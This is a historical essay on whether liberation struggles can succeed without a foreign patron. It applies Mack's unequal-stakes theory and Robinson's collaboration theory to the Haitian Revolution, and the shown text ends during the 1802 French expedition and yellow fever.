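# Liberation struggles that succeeded without a foreign patron: Haiti, Ireland and India, and what they imply for revolt under a single world power

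## What counts as winning without a foreign patron

Many of the peoples who threw off foreign rule in the last 250 years had another state's help. French troops and a French fleet fought beside the American rebels at Yorktown in 1781, and China and the Soviet Union armed the Vietnamese communists. People often cite Haiti, Ireland and India as exceptions. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, France's richest sugar colony, revolted in 1791, and the rebel generals proclaimed the independent state of Haiti on 1 January 1804. Most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1921–22 after a guerrilla war. India became independent in August 1947 after nearly three decades of mass campaigns against British rule.

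Unsponsored victories, in which rebels succeed without a foreign patron, matter because most colonies gained independence within one short period, when their rulers had powerful rivals. *Decolonization* (Jansen and Osterhammel, 2017) dates the process to roughly 1945–75, which leaves out Haiti and Ireland and includes India near the start. Two superpowers dominated those decades, and both were anti-colonial, according to Gresham College's *Decolonization*. If colonies became independent only because their rulers had rivals, then perhaps no revolt could dislodge a ruler without any, such as philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. An unsponsored victory looks like a counterexample to that argument.

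Whether a struggle counts as winning without a foreign patron depends on what other pressures the ruler faced at the time, and historians disagree about how much those pressures mattered. Darwin (2025), in *The Late Colonial State Revisited*, writes that scholars are no closer to an agreed explanation of decolonisation than they were fifty years ago. Some give most weight to nationalist resistance, others to politics in the metropole (the ruling country), and others to the shifting balance among the great powers. Darwin finds it most plausible that each of these kept setting off the others.

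### Patrons and other outside leverage

A foreign patron is a state that deliberately gives rebels arms, money, troops, bases or diplomatic backing. Yugoslavia was a patron of the communists in the Greek civil war of 1946–49. *External Support to Insurgencies* (Reider, 2014) reports that they had training camps, field hospitals and supply depots on the Yugoslav side of the border, and that they lost soon after Yugoslavia closed the border in 1949.

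The definition is narrower than Reider's, which includes any support from outside the territory's borders. He separates active support, which a state gives on purpose, from passive support, which occurs when a neighbour cannot keep rebels out. Here, only a state that gives active support counts as a patron. Thailand was not a patron of the communist guerrillas in the Malayan Emergency of 1948–60. They slipped into Thailand and back, but the Thai government gave them no direct help and had agreed to let Malayan police operate across the same border. Emigrants who send money or recruits are not a patron either, however much they send, because they are not a state.

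Outside leverage is a wider category that covers any pressure on the ruler from beyond the struggle, whether or not anyone meant it to help the rebels. Examples include a rival's war elsewhere, an epidemic among the garrison, a war debt, the demobilisation of an army and the opinion of foreign governments. Darwin describes a large case, arguing that before 1939 most colonies sat in a geopolitical "deep freeze" and their liberation was not an issue in international politics. After 1945 the United Nations charter and the Cold War ended that isolation, and being seen to repress nationalists did Britain more political damage than before, even where no state was arming them.

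Indonesia's revolt against the Dutch in the late 1940s is one borderline case. The United States threatened to cut off the Netherlands' Marshall Plan aid unless the Dutch came to terms. The pressure was financial, not military, but it was deliberate diplomatic backing for a settlement with the rebels, so the United States counts as a patron.

Record (2007), in *Beating Goliath*, found few if any rebel victories without foreign help, except against the most decrepit regimes. Most scholars in Reider's survey agree that outside support is critical, but some dissent. Chalmers Johnson argued in 1962 that the guerrillas in China and Cuba had won without secure refuges abroad, and that the loyalty of civilians decided how much such refuges were worth. But James Cross argued a year later that rebels against a reasonably competent government have little chance without large-scale support across a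 border. Cuba is weak evidence against Cross, since Reider attributes Castro's success to the corruption of the Batista regime. Ireland and India would be much stronger evidence, because Britain in 1921 or 1947 was short of money and soldiers but hardly decrepit.

### Mack: unequal stakes

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, the political scientist Andrew Mack (1975) used France's defeat in Indochina to explain why a weak side might win. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000, yet it lost after deploying nearly 200,000 men there after 1946. The Vietnamese could not invade France, so they could not destroy its ability to raise another army. France still had the material means to send one, but its government no longer had the political capacity to continue the war.

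Mack traced this to a difference in stakes. The war is "total" for people under occupation, who have nowhere to withdraw to, but "limited" for the occupying power, whose survival the rebels cannot threaten. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* argues that a limited war gets no automatic priority over a government's other aims, so its supporters must compete with others for money and men. Each reinforcement brings casualties and perhaps higher taxes or a draft, and the people who bear these burdens begin to doubt that they are necessary. If the army disperses to hold territory, its posts are weak enough to attack, and if it concentrates, it leaves districts unguarded. More troops would solve this problem but increase opposition at home.

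Rebels can therefore win by surviving while the ruling power's losses mount. Only 3 per cent of the French forces in Indochina took part in the battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954, yet the defeat made it politically impossible for France to continue the war. France left Algeria in 1962 even though its army had destroyed the rebel network in the capital and, by the estimates Reider cites, its border fortifications had cut infiltration by as much as 90 per cent.

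Mack's argument depends on how much the ruler has at stake. Arreguin-Toft (2001) notes that Robert Pape classes it as a "balance-of-interest" explanation, and Mack's own exceptions fit that label. The Soviet Union quickly crushed Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Mack thought the Soviet interest was large because Czechoslovakia was part of a buffer against the West, from which invaders had come twice that century, and because its example might have spread to the other satellites and to the Soviet Union itself. Settlers are another exception. White Rhodesians could not withdraw to a home country as French conscripts could, so both sides were fighting for survival, and Mack expected the settlers to fight with far less restraint. He gave less weight to the form of government. A dictatorship can silence protest and hide its losses, but its ruling elite will still quarrel over an expensive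 war, as Portugal's did over its wars in Africa.

Mack thought that such divisions could arise in any period and any international setting. If he was right, even a ruler without rivals would be vulnerable to them. But his evidence does not establish this, because he assumed that the rebels had avoided defeat and asked only how they went on to win. A patron's weapons and refuges matter most in avoiding defeat, and the rebels in Indochina and Algeria had both. Mack also said that no general theory of outside constraints was possible, since they depend on the period. His forecasts were mixed. Portugal left its African colonies in 1974–75, as he predicted, but he also wrote that the remaining question for Britain in Northern Ireland was when and how to withdraw, and half a century later Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom.

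### Robinson: rule through local recruits

Mack explained why a metropole will not send unlimited troops. In a 1972 essay, the British historian Ronald Robinson had already asked how it managed with so few, and his answer was what he called collaboration. *Cooperation and Empire*, by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, summarises his theory that people from the ruled societies helped to create, preserve and eventually dissolve the European empires by giving or withholding their services. No empire could send out enough governors, generals and tax collectors of its own, so it depended on soldiers, police and officials recruited from the ruled population.

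Britain held some colonies with very few of its own troops. Darwin reports that the standard garrison in Nyasaland, now Malawi, was one battalion of the King's African Rifles, and that both the battalion and the police were overwhelmingly African. Such forces were vulnerable even to mass demonstrations, and Darwin argues that their weakness hastened London's decision to concede independence. Britain did rule Malaya, Kenya and Cyprus harshly, but only by sending large reinforcements from a conscript army. A ruler can lose a territory like Nyasaland without losing a battle if its recruits stop obeying and it cannot replace them.

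Bührer and colleagues criticise Robinson for concentrating on elites and drawing too sharp a line between coloniser and colonised. They also dislike the word "collaboration", which suggests treason to a nation that often did not yet exist. For most cases they prefer "cooperation", though they admit it can make exploitation sound better than it was. Their most useful objection is that colonial states usually turned to violence when cooperation failed, so a clerk or soldier might obey as much from fear as for advantage. They add that even "forced cooperation" understates the dependence under slavery. Robinson's theory should therefore explain a good deal about India, where the British governed through Indian soldiers and officials, and rather less about Saint-Domingue, where most of the population was enslaved.

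### The holding-cost inequality

Mack's argument is about what a ruler will pay, and Robinson's about how many soldiers it has to pay for. A simple inequality joins them. Neither man wrote it, and it serves to compare cases, since nobody can measure all its terms. A ruler stays while

**V > F × (c + r)**

Here V is the territory's value to the ruler over some period, say a year, and F is the number of troops needed to hold it. Each soldier costs the ruler c in pay, supplies and risk of death, and would be worth r elsewhere, on another front or in civilian work. The right-hand side is the holding cost.

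Suppose a colony is worth 60 million a year and takes 20,000 soldiers to hold, each costing 1,000 and worth 500 elsewhere. The holding cost, counting both figures, is 30 million, so the ruler stays. If a war with a rival raises each soldier's value elsewhere to 2,500, the holding cost becomes 70 million and the ruler should leave, though the rebels have done nothing new. If there is no rival but local recruits desert, so that the colony needs 50,000 soldiers, the holding cost is 75 million and the ruler should also leave. In principle, then, rebels can win without any outside leverage, but only the historical cases can show whether any have.

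| Pressure on the ruler | Term it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| War with a peer rival | r rises | Each soldier is worth more on the other front |
| Disease in the garrison | c and F rise | Each soldier is likelier to die, and the ruler must send replacements |
| Debt | c rises | The ruler pays interest on each soldier's wages |
| Demobilisation | r rises | Fewer soldiers remain for all the ruler's other tasks |
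| Hostile foreign opinion | V falls | Staying puts loans, trade or alliances at risk |
| Desertion by local recruits | F rises | Troops from the metropole must do the recruits' work |

All of these are outside leverage except the last, desertion, which usually comes from within the struggle. In Indochina, F rose roughly thirteenfold, from 15,000 men to nearly 200,000. A ruler can also have a patron, and by then the United States was paying most of the financial cost, which lowered c for France.

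A peer rival, meaning a state strong enough to threaten the ruler's vital interests, can also make it harder for rebels to win. Moscow valued Czechoslovakia more because holding it kept the West out, so the rival raised V as well as r. Without any rivals, the ruler could use more soldiers against rebels but would have less reason to hold some territories.

The inequality has two weaknesses. It treats the ruler as a single decision-maker, whereas Mack describes the metropole as a set of quarrelling factions, and a settler in Algiers valued Algeria far more than a taxpayer in Lyon did. It can also become circular, because if France leaves, one can always say that V must have been too low. The inequality explains a decision only when the evidence for its terms predates it, such as estimates of the troops needed or what ministers told one another about money.

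### Three tests for each case

1. Did any state act as a foreign patron?
2. What else raised the ruler's holding cost?
3. What happened when the same people, or a similar one, revolted without that pressure?

A foreign state counts as a patron only if it delivers support. A promise of rifles that never arrive shows that a government wished the rebels well, but explains little about why they won. A state at war with the ruler for its own reasons provides only outside leverage until it deliberately supplies or backs the rebels, and it may play both roles in one war. The holding-cost test depends partly on dates, since pressure that began after the ruler had decided to leave cannot have caused that decision.

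Comparison is the hardest test to run well, as three post-war revolts show. Reider lists the Huk rebellion in the Philippines (1946–54), the Malayan Emergency and the Mau Mau rising in Kenya (1952–60) as revolts without outside support, and all three failed. But each had other handicaps. Mau Mau drew mainly on one people, the Kikuyu. The Huks fought a newly independent Philippine government, which had no metropole to withdraw to, so Mack's argument hardly applies to it. Britain had conscripts to send to Malaya and Kenya. The three failures are therefore equally consistent with the view that rebels need a patron and the view that they lose to any ruler with soldiers to spare.

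### What success means

A struggle counts as a success if it helps cause the metropole to give up the power to govern the territory and to dismiss its government. Formal independence is not enough, so Egypt in 1922 does not count. Britain declared it independent that year, after a violent rising and two years of non-cooperation by Egyptian politicians. But according to Darwin, Egyptian foreign policy still had to suit Britain, the Suez Canal was off limits to Egyptian ministers, and a British garrison stayed in the middle of Cairo. As late as 1935, the British High Commissioner let the king know that he would lose his throne if he appointed an unfriendly government. Historians call control at this distance informal empire. *Informal Empire* notes that local collaboration made it workable, as it did formal rule.

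Dominion status counts as winning. It was the first legal form of independence in both Ireland and India, and it meant self-government with allegiance to the British Crown, as in Canada. In Darwin's account, the dominions were free from administrative interference from London. Partition makes a success partial. Six Irish counties stayed in the United Kingdom, so the Irish rebels won only part of the island. British India was divided into India and Pakistan, which was a heavy loss to those who had wanted one country, but Britain gave up both. Haiti had ruled itself for twenty-one years when France demanded 150 million francs in 1825 in return for recognition. The indemnity made Haiti's victory far more expensive but did not undo it.

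A revolt can fail and still help bring about independence. The British had beaten Mau Mau by 1960. In February 1962 the Colonial Secretary nevertheless told the Cabinet that Kenyan independence could not wait, because "over everything broods the threat of Mau Mau", and Kenya became independent the next year. Fear of another war was still part of what made Kenya hard to hold.

Such terms also help decide whether a ruler leaves at all. Strictly, V is the difference between what a territory is worth under the ruler's control and what the ruler can still draw from it after leaving, so every concession that protects the old ruler's trade, bases or investments lowers V. Mack used this to explain why Portugal held on to its African colonies for so long. Britain and France could hand over the costs of administration and keep the returns on their investments. Portugal was too poor to dominate its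 colonies' economies from outside, so it stood to lose nearly everything when it gave up formal rule.

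## Saint-Domingue, 1791–1801: a slave revolt among rival empires

Few colonies have been worth as much to their ruler as Saint-Domingue was to France in 1789. It was scarcely bigger than Belgium, but it produced 40 per cent of the world's sugar and 60 per cent of its coffee, according to Geggus (1978) in *The British Occupation of Saint Domingue 1793-98*. It accounted for about 40 per cent of France's foreign trade, and several million people in France depended directly on that trade, so France would give up the colony only if holding it became extraordinarily expensive.

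Enslaved Africans and their descendants did the work in Saint-Domingue. In 1790 the colony had about 450,000 slaves and 30,000 whites, according to *El epistolario de una alianza* (Pinto Tortosa, 2021), and slave ships were landing nearly 40,000 more captives a year. Free people of colour, who were of African or mixed descent, did not have the political rights of whites, though some had grown prosperous.

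Slaves outnumbered whites fifteen to one in Saint-Domingue, but Geggus points out that they had resisted comparatively little before their revolt, the only successful slave revolt in the world. His explanation therefore stresses outside factors, including the French Revolution. By 1791 the colony had been through three years of agitation and violence at every level of society. In 1790 Vincent Ogé, a free man of colour who had secretly returned from Paris, led about 300 men in a rising. When it failed, he fled across the border to Santo Domingo, the Spanish colony that covered the rest of the island. The Spanish handed him back, and the French executed him in February 1791.

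The slaves rose six months later. Landers, in *Black Rebels and Royal Auxiliaries Before, During, and After the French Revolution*, describes a meeting on 14 August 1791 where some 200 slave drivers from about 100 estates on the northern plain planned the revolt. The plotters met again on 22 August and swore an oath, and within hours several thousand slaves were attacking whites and burning cane fields. The fires eventually destroyed more than 1,000 plantations. According to one report, a week into the revolt the rebels numbered 10,000 in three armies, but only 700 or 800 had horses and reasonable weapons.

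### Spanish guns, 1791–92

Spain was officially neutral at first. The Spanish governor, Joaquín García, cited neutrality when he refused the French governor's request for help, and in November 1791 King Charles IV ordered his colonial governors to observe "perfect neutrality". Spanish colonists and soldiers still sold the rebels guns and supplies across the border, and Landers judges that this contraband sustained the rebellion.

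Historians disagree about whether the Spanish state was behind the trade. Pinto Tortosa discusses two notes of 4 October 1791 in which Toussaint Louverture, a former slave then serving under the rebel general Georges Biassou, mentions goods he had requested from "the Spaniard" and expected any day. If this man was an official, Spain was helping the rebels within weeks of the rising, but another historian, Philippe Girard, thinks he was a merchant. Pinto Tortosa finds no official Spanish part in the outbreak, though French planters accused Spain of provoking it. He does think Spain's neutrality may have been a pretence, since its chief minister had advised the king in 1789 to secretly fund French royalists. The evidence shows a brisk illegal trade that the Spanish government failed to stop, which is not enough to make Spain a patron before 1793.

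The rebels did badly enough in these months to consider giving up. On 4 December 1791 Biassou, Toussaint and Jean-François Papillon, the most senior rebel general, offered to send their followers back to the plantations in return for freedom and political rights for themselves, their families and their officers. Toussaint persuaded Biassou to reduce the number of pardons he demanded. Landers attributes the offer to months of fierce fighting and the rebels' shortage of supplies. The war continued partly because the planters' assembly rudely rejected the offer, which would have required few concessions from them.

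France then sent 6,000 more soldiers. Disease killed half the army within months, and one National Guard unit lost 60 per cent of its men within three months of landing. The survivors, led by an energetic general, Étienne Laveaux, still attacked the rebels around Le Cap, the main northern port. By early 1793 the rebels had held out for a year and a half without a patron, using smuggled weapons against an army that was dying of fever, but they had not come close to expelling the French.

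### Spain enlists the rebels, 1793

The French Republic executed Louis XVI, a cousin of Charles IV of Spain, in January 1793, and France was soon at war with both Spain and Britain. On 22 February Charles told García to prepare for war and to start bringing the rebels over to the Spanish side. García's intermediary was José Vázquez, a priest of mixed descent in the border town of Dajabón, whom Jean-François already trusted.

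Pinto Tortosa traces the bargain through the rebels' surviving letters to Vázquez. On 6 May 1793 Jean-François, Biassou and two of their officers swore loyalty to the king of Spain. That day they also asked for arms and equipment, including 400 sabres and 400 pistols, as well as communion bread, black mourning crêpe, writing paper and sealing wax. Three days later they thanked the Spanish for wine and ham. In late June their forces crossed the border and joined the Spanish colonial army as the Black Auxiliaries of Charles IV.

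According to Johnson's *Becoming Spanish in Florida*, Spain offered the leaders and their families freedom and gave them military posts. In November García presented Jean-François, Biassou and Toussaint with gold medals bearing the king's portrait. Landers reports that Biassou and Jean-François each claimed 5,000 to 6,000 men, and Pinto Tortosa cites slightly higher figures, totalling nearly 13,000. By early 1794 the Auxiliaries controlled the whole northern plain.

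This was patronage in the full sense. The leaders had chosen the patron that offered them the most, but Spain had so far offered nothing to other slaves. It wanted to defeat France and perhaps recover the western part of the island, and it had no intention of ending slavery. *Unexploited Sources for the History of the Haitian Revolution* describes the policy as an extraordinary experiment in which rebel slaves joined a European army to defend a slave society. Vázquez, an admirer of the Auxiliaries, wrote in December 1793 that they had given the king 200 slaves.

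### Emancipation under invasion

Two civil commissioners, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax and Étienne Polverel, by now represented France in the colony. In June 1793 they fell out with the governor, Thomas Galbaud, who had the support of merchants and sailors in Le Cap. The commissioners called in black rebels from the surrounding woods to fight for them, and much of the city burned. On 29 August Sonthonax declared all the slaves in the north free. Polverel freed those in the west and south by the end of October.

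A shortage of troops helps explain why Sonthonax freed the slaves. Geggus estimates that only 3,000 to 3,500 of the French troops sent to the colony were still alive in August 1793, while Spain had recruited at least three times as many black soldiers. British troops landed in September. According to Brown University's *War and occupation (1793-1798)*, Sonthonax later told a hostile inquiry in Paris that the colony would have fallen entirely to foreign invaders if he had not freed the slaves, and that his decree had given the Republic 200,000 soldiers "in a single day". He was defending his career, and 200,000 is plainly too high, since it is nearly half of everyone enslaved in 1790, including children. But his account of the danger is consistent with the troop figures.

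One reason for the decree was that thousands of people in the north had already freed themselves, and France had no army capable of putting them back to work. Another was the war, because France needed these people as soldiers and Spain was already recruiting them. Spain had offered freedom to its black officers and their families, so France went further and offered it to everyone. On 4 February 1794 the National Convention, France's revolutionary parliament, confirmed the decree and extended it to all French colonies.

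The bid failed at first. The rebel leaders reportedly told Sonthonax that they had always obeyed a king and could not recognise him until he enthroned one. The commissioners sent Macaya to win them over, but he joined them instead. The rebels' talk of loyalty to kings may have been sincere, but it was also useful when seeking help from the Spanish crown.

### Toussaint changes sides

Toussaint left the Spanish side for the French Republic in mid-1794. Dubois, in *Toussaint in Power*, says that he decided to switch when he learned that the Convention had abolished slavery. The dates make this uncertain. Laveaux wrote that Toussaint had joined the Republic on 6 May, but Toussaint later put the change in June and gave the emancipation law as his reason. If Laveaux was right, Toussaint may have switched before he had reliable news from Paris, though Sonthonax's own emancipation decree was by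 then eight months old.

Ambition may also have played a part. Biassou and Jean-François outranked Toussaint in the Spanish service, and Toussaint had attacked Biassou's camp in March. Geggus also points to pressure from below. At the beginning of 1794, some of the Auxiliaries and unarmed plantation workers resisted Spanish attempts to restore slavery in territory Spain had conquered. A few months later Toussaint backed that movement, for what Geggus calls a variety of reasons. Toussaint, who had offered in 1791 to send his followers back to the fields, now led an army committed to general freedom.

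Toussaint Louverture took many troops with him when he left the Spanish side, and he quickly defeated his former allies at several strategic points in the north. France claimed the whole island in 1795. Biassou stayed loyal to Spain and moved to Florida the next year.

### The British occupation, 1793–98

White planters who feared both the Republic and their own slaves invited British troops in from Jamaica. The first 600 landed in September 1793, and the force took Port-au-Prince, the capital, in June 1794. Britain held parts of the west and south for five years and maintained slavery there. Britain was the ex-slaves' enemy, but its invasion gave France another reason to depend on them.

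The occupation is notorious for its death toll. In *Yellow Fever in the 1790s*, Geggus (1979) calculated the losses from regimental and garrison returns. Of about 20,200 British soldiers sent to Saint-Domingue, some 12,700 died and nearly 1,500 went home as invalids. About 2,500 seamen also died, and perhaps 1,000 soldiers died on the way out. The foreign regiments in British pay lost another 2,500 to 5,000 men.

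Other totals are much higher. Colonel Malenfant, a French officer who published a book on the colony in 1814, put the total at 45,000 white soldiers. Sir John Fortescue, the historian of the British army, thought at least 15,000 had died before 1797. The figure of 100,000 sometimes given for Saint-Domingue comes from his total for all of Britain's West Indian campaigns, and half of those men were invalids rather than dead. Geggus rejects Malenfant's estimate and doubts Fortescue's. He also thinks the government understated its losses when it told Parliament that 7,530 British soldiers had died by September 1796, since the true number was about 9,000. His count is far better founded than the larger ones, though few returns survive for the last year of the occupation and he does not claim to be accurate within 500 men.

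Nearly all of these men died of disease, and yellow fever, which was most dangerous to newcomers, was probably the leading cause. Geggus doubts that combat killed many more than 1,000 British soldiers, and thinks the number was probably much lower. One cavalry regiment at Saint-Marc lost 500 men in eleven months, only seven of them in action. Before the Revolution the French garrison had lost on average about 6 per cent of its men a year, while British regiments usually lost between 50 and 75 per cent.

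Disease and Toussaint's army of ex-slaves together forced the British out. The British lost most of their force to fever, and by July 1798 only 2,100 of their soldiers remained, too few to hold their posts against his army. Disease alone does not explain the withdrawal, because the British death rate was lowest in 1797–98, when the survivors had become acclimatised and the fighting was hardest.

The occupied zone also allows a rough comparison between slaves with and without a friendly army nearby. Using officials' inventories of absentee owners' estates from 1796–97, Geggus estimates that well over half the slaves had gone from plantations in the parish of Port-au-Prince, but well under a fifth from Arcahaye and the Grand' Anse. For those who ran away during the occupation, he thinks the most important influence was perhaps how close the plantation lay to wooded no-man's-land or to territory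 held by the Republic. The Grand' Anse also had an unusually high ratio of whites to blacks, and slaves there did plot revolts, which informers betrayed. The comparison is therefore imperfect, but it suggests that escape depended heavily on having somewhere to go.

### Toussaint's power inside the French Republic

After 1794, the French army in Saint-Domingue came to depend almost entirely on black troops. This was an extreme case of the dependence on local recruits that Robinson describes, because the recruits were the former rebels and France had few soldiers of its own to use against them. Officers of mixed descent attempted a coup in March 1796, and Geggus judges that its failure left Toussaint the most powerful man in the colony.

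Smaller armed bands also joined Toussaint. One leader, Dieudonné, was apparently trying for the second time to take his men to the British when he was overthrown in February 1796. The Dokos maroons, a community of escaped slaves who had traded with the Spanish and considered siding with the British, opened relations with Toussaint some months later. While several empires competed for black soldiers, each of these groups could choose among them. Toussaint had the advantage of commanding the largest force on the side that had abolished slavery.

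### Agreements with Britain and the United States

The United States had at first sided with the slaveholders. George Washington's government sent French authorities $700,000 to help put down the revolt, according to GBH News. Policy changed under his successor, John Adams. Since 1798 the United States had been fighting France in the Quasi-War, an undeclared naval war over French attacks on American merchant ships. Toussaint governed a French colony but wanted to trade with France's enemies, and American merchants wanted to sell to him.

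In 1798 Toussaint sent a white colonist, Joseph Bunel, to Philadelphia. Bunel met secretly with Secretary of State Timothy Pickering and two members of Congress, then saw President Adams twice. Congress made it possible to resume trade with Saint-Domingue, and in 1799 Adams sent Edward Stevens there as consul general, a rank governments usually gave to representatives in independent countries. In our terms this was diplomatic backing, although Toussaint was still a French general.

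In June 1799, soon after the British had left, Toussaint also reached an agreement with Stevens and the British general Thomas Maitland that included a ban on weapons purchases by Saint-Domingue (Scherr 2013, *Arms and Men*). Britain and the United States were willing to do business with Toussaint, but both had to consider the slaves in their own territories. Scherr argues that the State Department was prepared to risk war with him in order to conciliate Britain and protect slavery.

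### American warships at Jacmel

The United States gave Toussaint military help in a civil war against André Rigaud, a general of mixed descent who had also fought for the Republic. Rigaud held the south and refused to submit to Toussaint, and fighting began in 1799. According to the USS Constitution Museum, which holds papers from the American squadron, the squadron's ships had orders to support Toussaint in any way they could. They were to stop Rigaud's small armed vessels and any neutral ships that might be supplying him, but to avoid attacking the French navy unless it fired first.

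Toussaint was attacking Jacmel, a port on the south coast, when the USS *General Greene* arrived. On 27 February 1800 its captain, Christopher Perry, bombarded Rigaud's forts while Toussaint's army attacked by land. The museum calls the action a critical success and suggests it may have been the first time an American warship fought in support of an ally. Toussaint thanked the crew with 10,000 pounds of coffee. Some naval officers considered this a bribe, so in June the squadron's commander, Silas Talbot, told another captain to refuse any such presents.

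Talbot wrote in his orders that it was important to subdue Rigaud because Rigaud's forces had been attacking the lives and property of American citizens. American officers were protecting trade, and Toussaint was the local ruler most likely to allow it. Toussaint won the war in August 1800.

### The dispute over American arms

It is less clear whether the United States also armed Toussaint. According to Scherr, most historians assume that American merchants supplied him with abundant munitions and that the Adams administration did too. He argues that they have overlooked the legal restrictions. In 1797 Congress banned arms exports for the duration of the Quasi-War, and from June 1798 until August 1799 Americans could not legally trade with France or its colonies. The agreement of June 1799 barred Toussaint from buying weapons. The only specific arms deal that other historians cite, between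 Pickering and the Boston merchant Stephen Higginson, never went through.

Scherr accepts that American shippers smuggled weapons to Saint-Domingue between 1799 and 1801 but thinks the quantities were probably fairly insignificant. He dates the first legal arms sales to Thomas Jefferson's presidency, which began in March 1801. These sales were substantial, and France protested. On arms at least, Scherr largely reverses the usual picture of Adams as Haiti's friend and Jefferson as its enemy.

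The historian Ronald Angelo Johnson gives the Adams administration a larger role. According to GBH News's account of his work, Talbot and General Moyse, Toussaint's adopted nephew, planned aboard the USS *Constitution* or at the dinner that followed to supply extra munitions in breach of American law, and then did so. If so, Talbot, the senior American naval officer in the area, was one of the smugglers, and the trade is hard to describe as purely private even though Congress had forbidden it.

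The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because both describe weapons arriving illegally and neither gives a total. Scherr's legal evidence is strong against an open government programme, but we cannot infer from a ban how much was smuggled, and in Johnson's example at least one officer ignored it. The safest conclusion is that some American weapons reached Toussaint before 1802 and that nobody has shown they were decisive. Even without the weapons, the United States counts as a patron, because its navy had orders to help him and did so at Jacmel.

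### What the rebels owed their patrons by 1801

By the first test, Spain was a patron in 1793–94 and the United States was one in 1799–1800, so the Haitian Revolution as a whole does not count as an unsponsored victory.

The rebels owed more to Spain, which supplied them when they were still short of weapons, gave them a secure border to fall back on, and turned loosely organised bands into a force that could hold the northern plain. Some of that force then followed Toussaint to the French side, so Spain had helped to build the army that defeated it. The rebels might have survived 1793 without Spanish help, since they had survived 1792, but their peace offer of December 1791 shows that their leaders had once doubted they could survive alone.

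The American contribution came later and was smaller. By 1800 Toussaint had already outlasted the Spanish and the British, and his army was besieging Jacmel without American help. The American bombardment probably shortened the war with Rigaud, but it did nothing directly to remove French rule, because Rigaud was a rival for power inside the colony and both men claimed to serve France.

The rebels perhaps owed most to the rivalry among the empires, which gave them leverage. France freed the slaves when it was short of soldiers and two enemies were closing in. Britain tried to restore the old order and lost most of the army it sent. But the rebels themselves had created the army that the empires were competing to recruit. There was no black army on the northern plain in August 1791, and every later offer depended on thousands of people having refused to go back to work.

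By 1801 Toussaint had still not tried to win independence. His constitution of that year made him governor and declared the colony's citizens "free and French". Aspects of History's *Napoleon’s Brush With ‘Black Spartacus’* says that he thought independence neither desirable nor possible at the time, and wanted a self-governing colony under French protection. He was also losing his foreign support. Jefferson recalled the American squadron and replaced Stevens with a lower-ranking commercial agent. Toussaint complained to the new secretary of state, James Madison, that the relationship built with Adams was being destroyed.

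## Saint-Domingue, 1802–1804: the French expedition, yellow fever and the British blockade

Toussaint was largely out of France's reach while France was at war with Britain. Napoleon Bonaparte, who had ruled France as First Consul since his coup of November 1799, suspected him of preparing for independence. Bonaparte considered sending a fleet several times in 1799 and 1800 but dropped the plan each time. In his naval history of the expedition, Girard traces it to an order of 4 May 1801 to prepare 3,600 troops at Brest, who would still have had to slip past the British blockade. On 6 October Bonaparte approved preliminary peace terms with Britain, and the next day he raised the force at Brest to 6,000 men, with another 5,600 to sail from other ports.

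### Peace lets the fleet sail

Bonaparte needed British consent as well as peace, because he wanted the fleet to leave that autumn, months before the final treaty, so that his soldiers could fight before the summer fevers. The British government approved of bringing former slaves under control, but the size of the fleet alarmed it because the same ships could attack Jamaica. It refused to supply the expedition from Jamaica and decided to send a squadron to match the French ship for ship. The peace was therefore an armed truce, but it opened the Atlantic to French troopships for about a year and a half.

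Bonaparte's advisers expected a great deal from the colony. According to Murgueitio Manrique (2025), in *El virus mortífero*, the treasury minister, who had once helped to govern Saint-Domingue, put the damage there at 300 million francs, and one advocate of reconquest promised France a trade surplus of 70 million once the colony recovered. The colony's trade had employed 15,000 sailors before the Revolution, and according to Girard, Bonaparte hoped that reviving it would train crews for the next war with Britain. Part of V, the colony's value to France, thus came from the rivalry with Britain.

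Victoire Leclerc, Bonaparte's brother-in-law, commanded the expedition. His orders were to announce peaceful intentions, occupy all the main ports at once and deport every leading officer of colour. The plan did not mention slavery. Girard's figures for seven ports add up to about 19,500 soldiers in the first wave, while Murgueitio Manrique puts the total at 24,500. By the spring of 1802, two-thirds of the French navy, 32 ships of the line and 22 frigates, had reached the colony.

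Bad weather and poor planning delayed the French. The Brest squadron left on 14 December and waited a week in a gale for ships that had already gone ahead. Girard thinks the delay was highly significant, because if the French had arrived in late November, they would have found Toussaint fighting a rebellion led by his nephew Moyse and had more time before the fever season.

### Toussaint's defeat, February to June 1802

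Toussaint had more than 16,000 soldiers when the French landed in early February. His general Henri Christophe burned Le Cap before Leclerc could take it, but other French troops captured Port-au-Prince intact. Toussaint retreated inland, burning what he could not hold. At Crête-à-Pierrot, a fort in the Artibonite valley, about 1,200 men under Jean-Jacques Dessalines held off a much larger French force for much of March. The French eventually took the fort, but they had 1,500 to 2,000 men killed or wounded.

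Several of Toussaint's generals had joined Leclerc at once, as Forsdick notes in *The Leclerc Expedition*. Christophe went over in April, and Dessalines and Toussaint soon followed. Leclerc let the generals keep their ranks and confined Toussaint to his plantation in early May. According to Halpern's 2014 review, *Philippe R. Girard, The Slaves who Defeated Napoléon*, the French lured Toussaint into a trap on 6 June and shipped him to France nine days later, and he died in a mountain prison on 7 April 1803.

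The campaign of February to April 1802 comes close to the comparison needed for our third test, in which the same people fight a ruler under no outside pressure. France was at peace with Britain and allied with Spain, and yellow fever had barely begun. Toussaint Louverture's army, which had outlasted the Spanish and the British, lost in about three months.

But Toussaint was also politically weak that spring. His government had made former slaves keep working on the plantations, and they had revolted against him several times over this. Leclerc claimed to come in peace and had not openly threatened emancipation, so many people had little reason to die for Toussaint's government in March, even if they would have fought to the end against a return to slavery.

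### How yellow fever killed an army

The fever began as the fighting stopped. The army doctor Nicolas Gilbert wrote in his *Histoire médicale de l'armée française, à Saint-Domingue* (passage translated in Saint-Domingue Lost) that it appeared at Le Cap in mid-April 1802 and worsened daily as the weather got hotter. His first case, Leclerc's valet, recovered after two weeks. The next two were young aides to French generals, and both were dead by the fifth day. Their doctors had prescribed chicken broth, enemas and, for one, bleeding.

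Neither Gilbert nor any other doctor then knew that mosquitoes carried the disease. The environmental historian McNeill (2013) explains in *Mosquito Revolutions* that the female *Aedes aegypti* picks up the virus from one person's blood and passes it to the next person she bites. She rarely strays far from people, and she lays her eggs in barrels, cisterns, jars and wells, which every port needed to supply its ships. Sugar plantations also suited her, because the clay pots they used to drain molasses from the sugar stood empty for most of the year and caught the rain.

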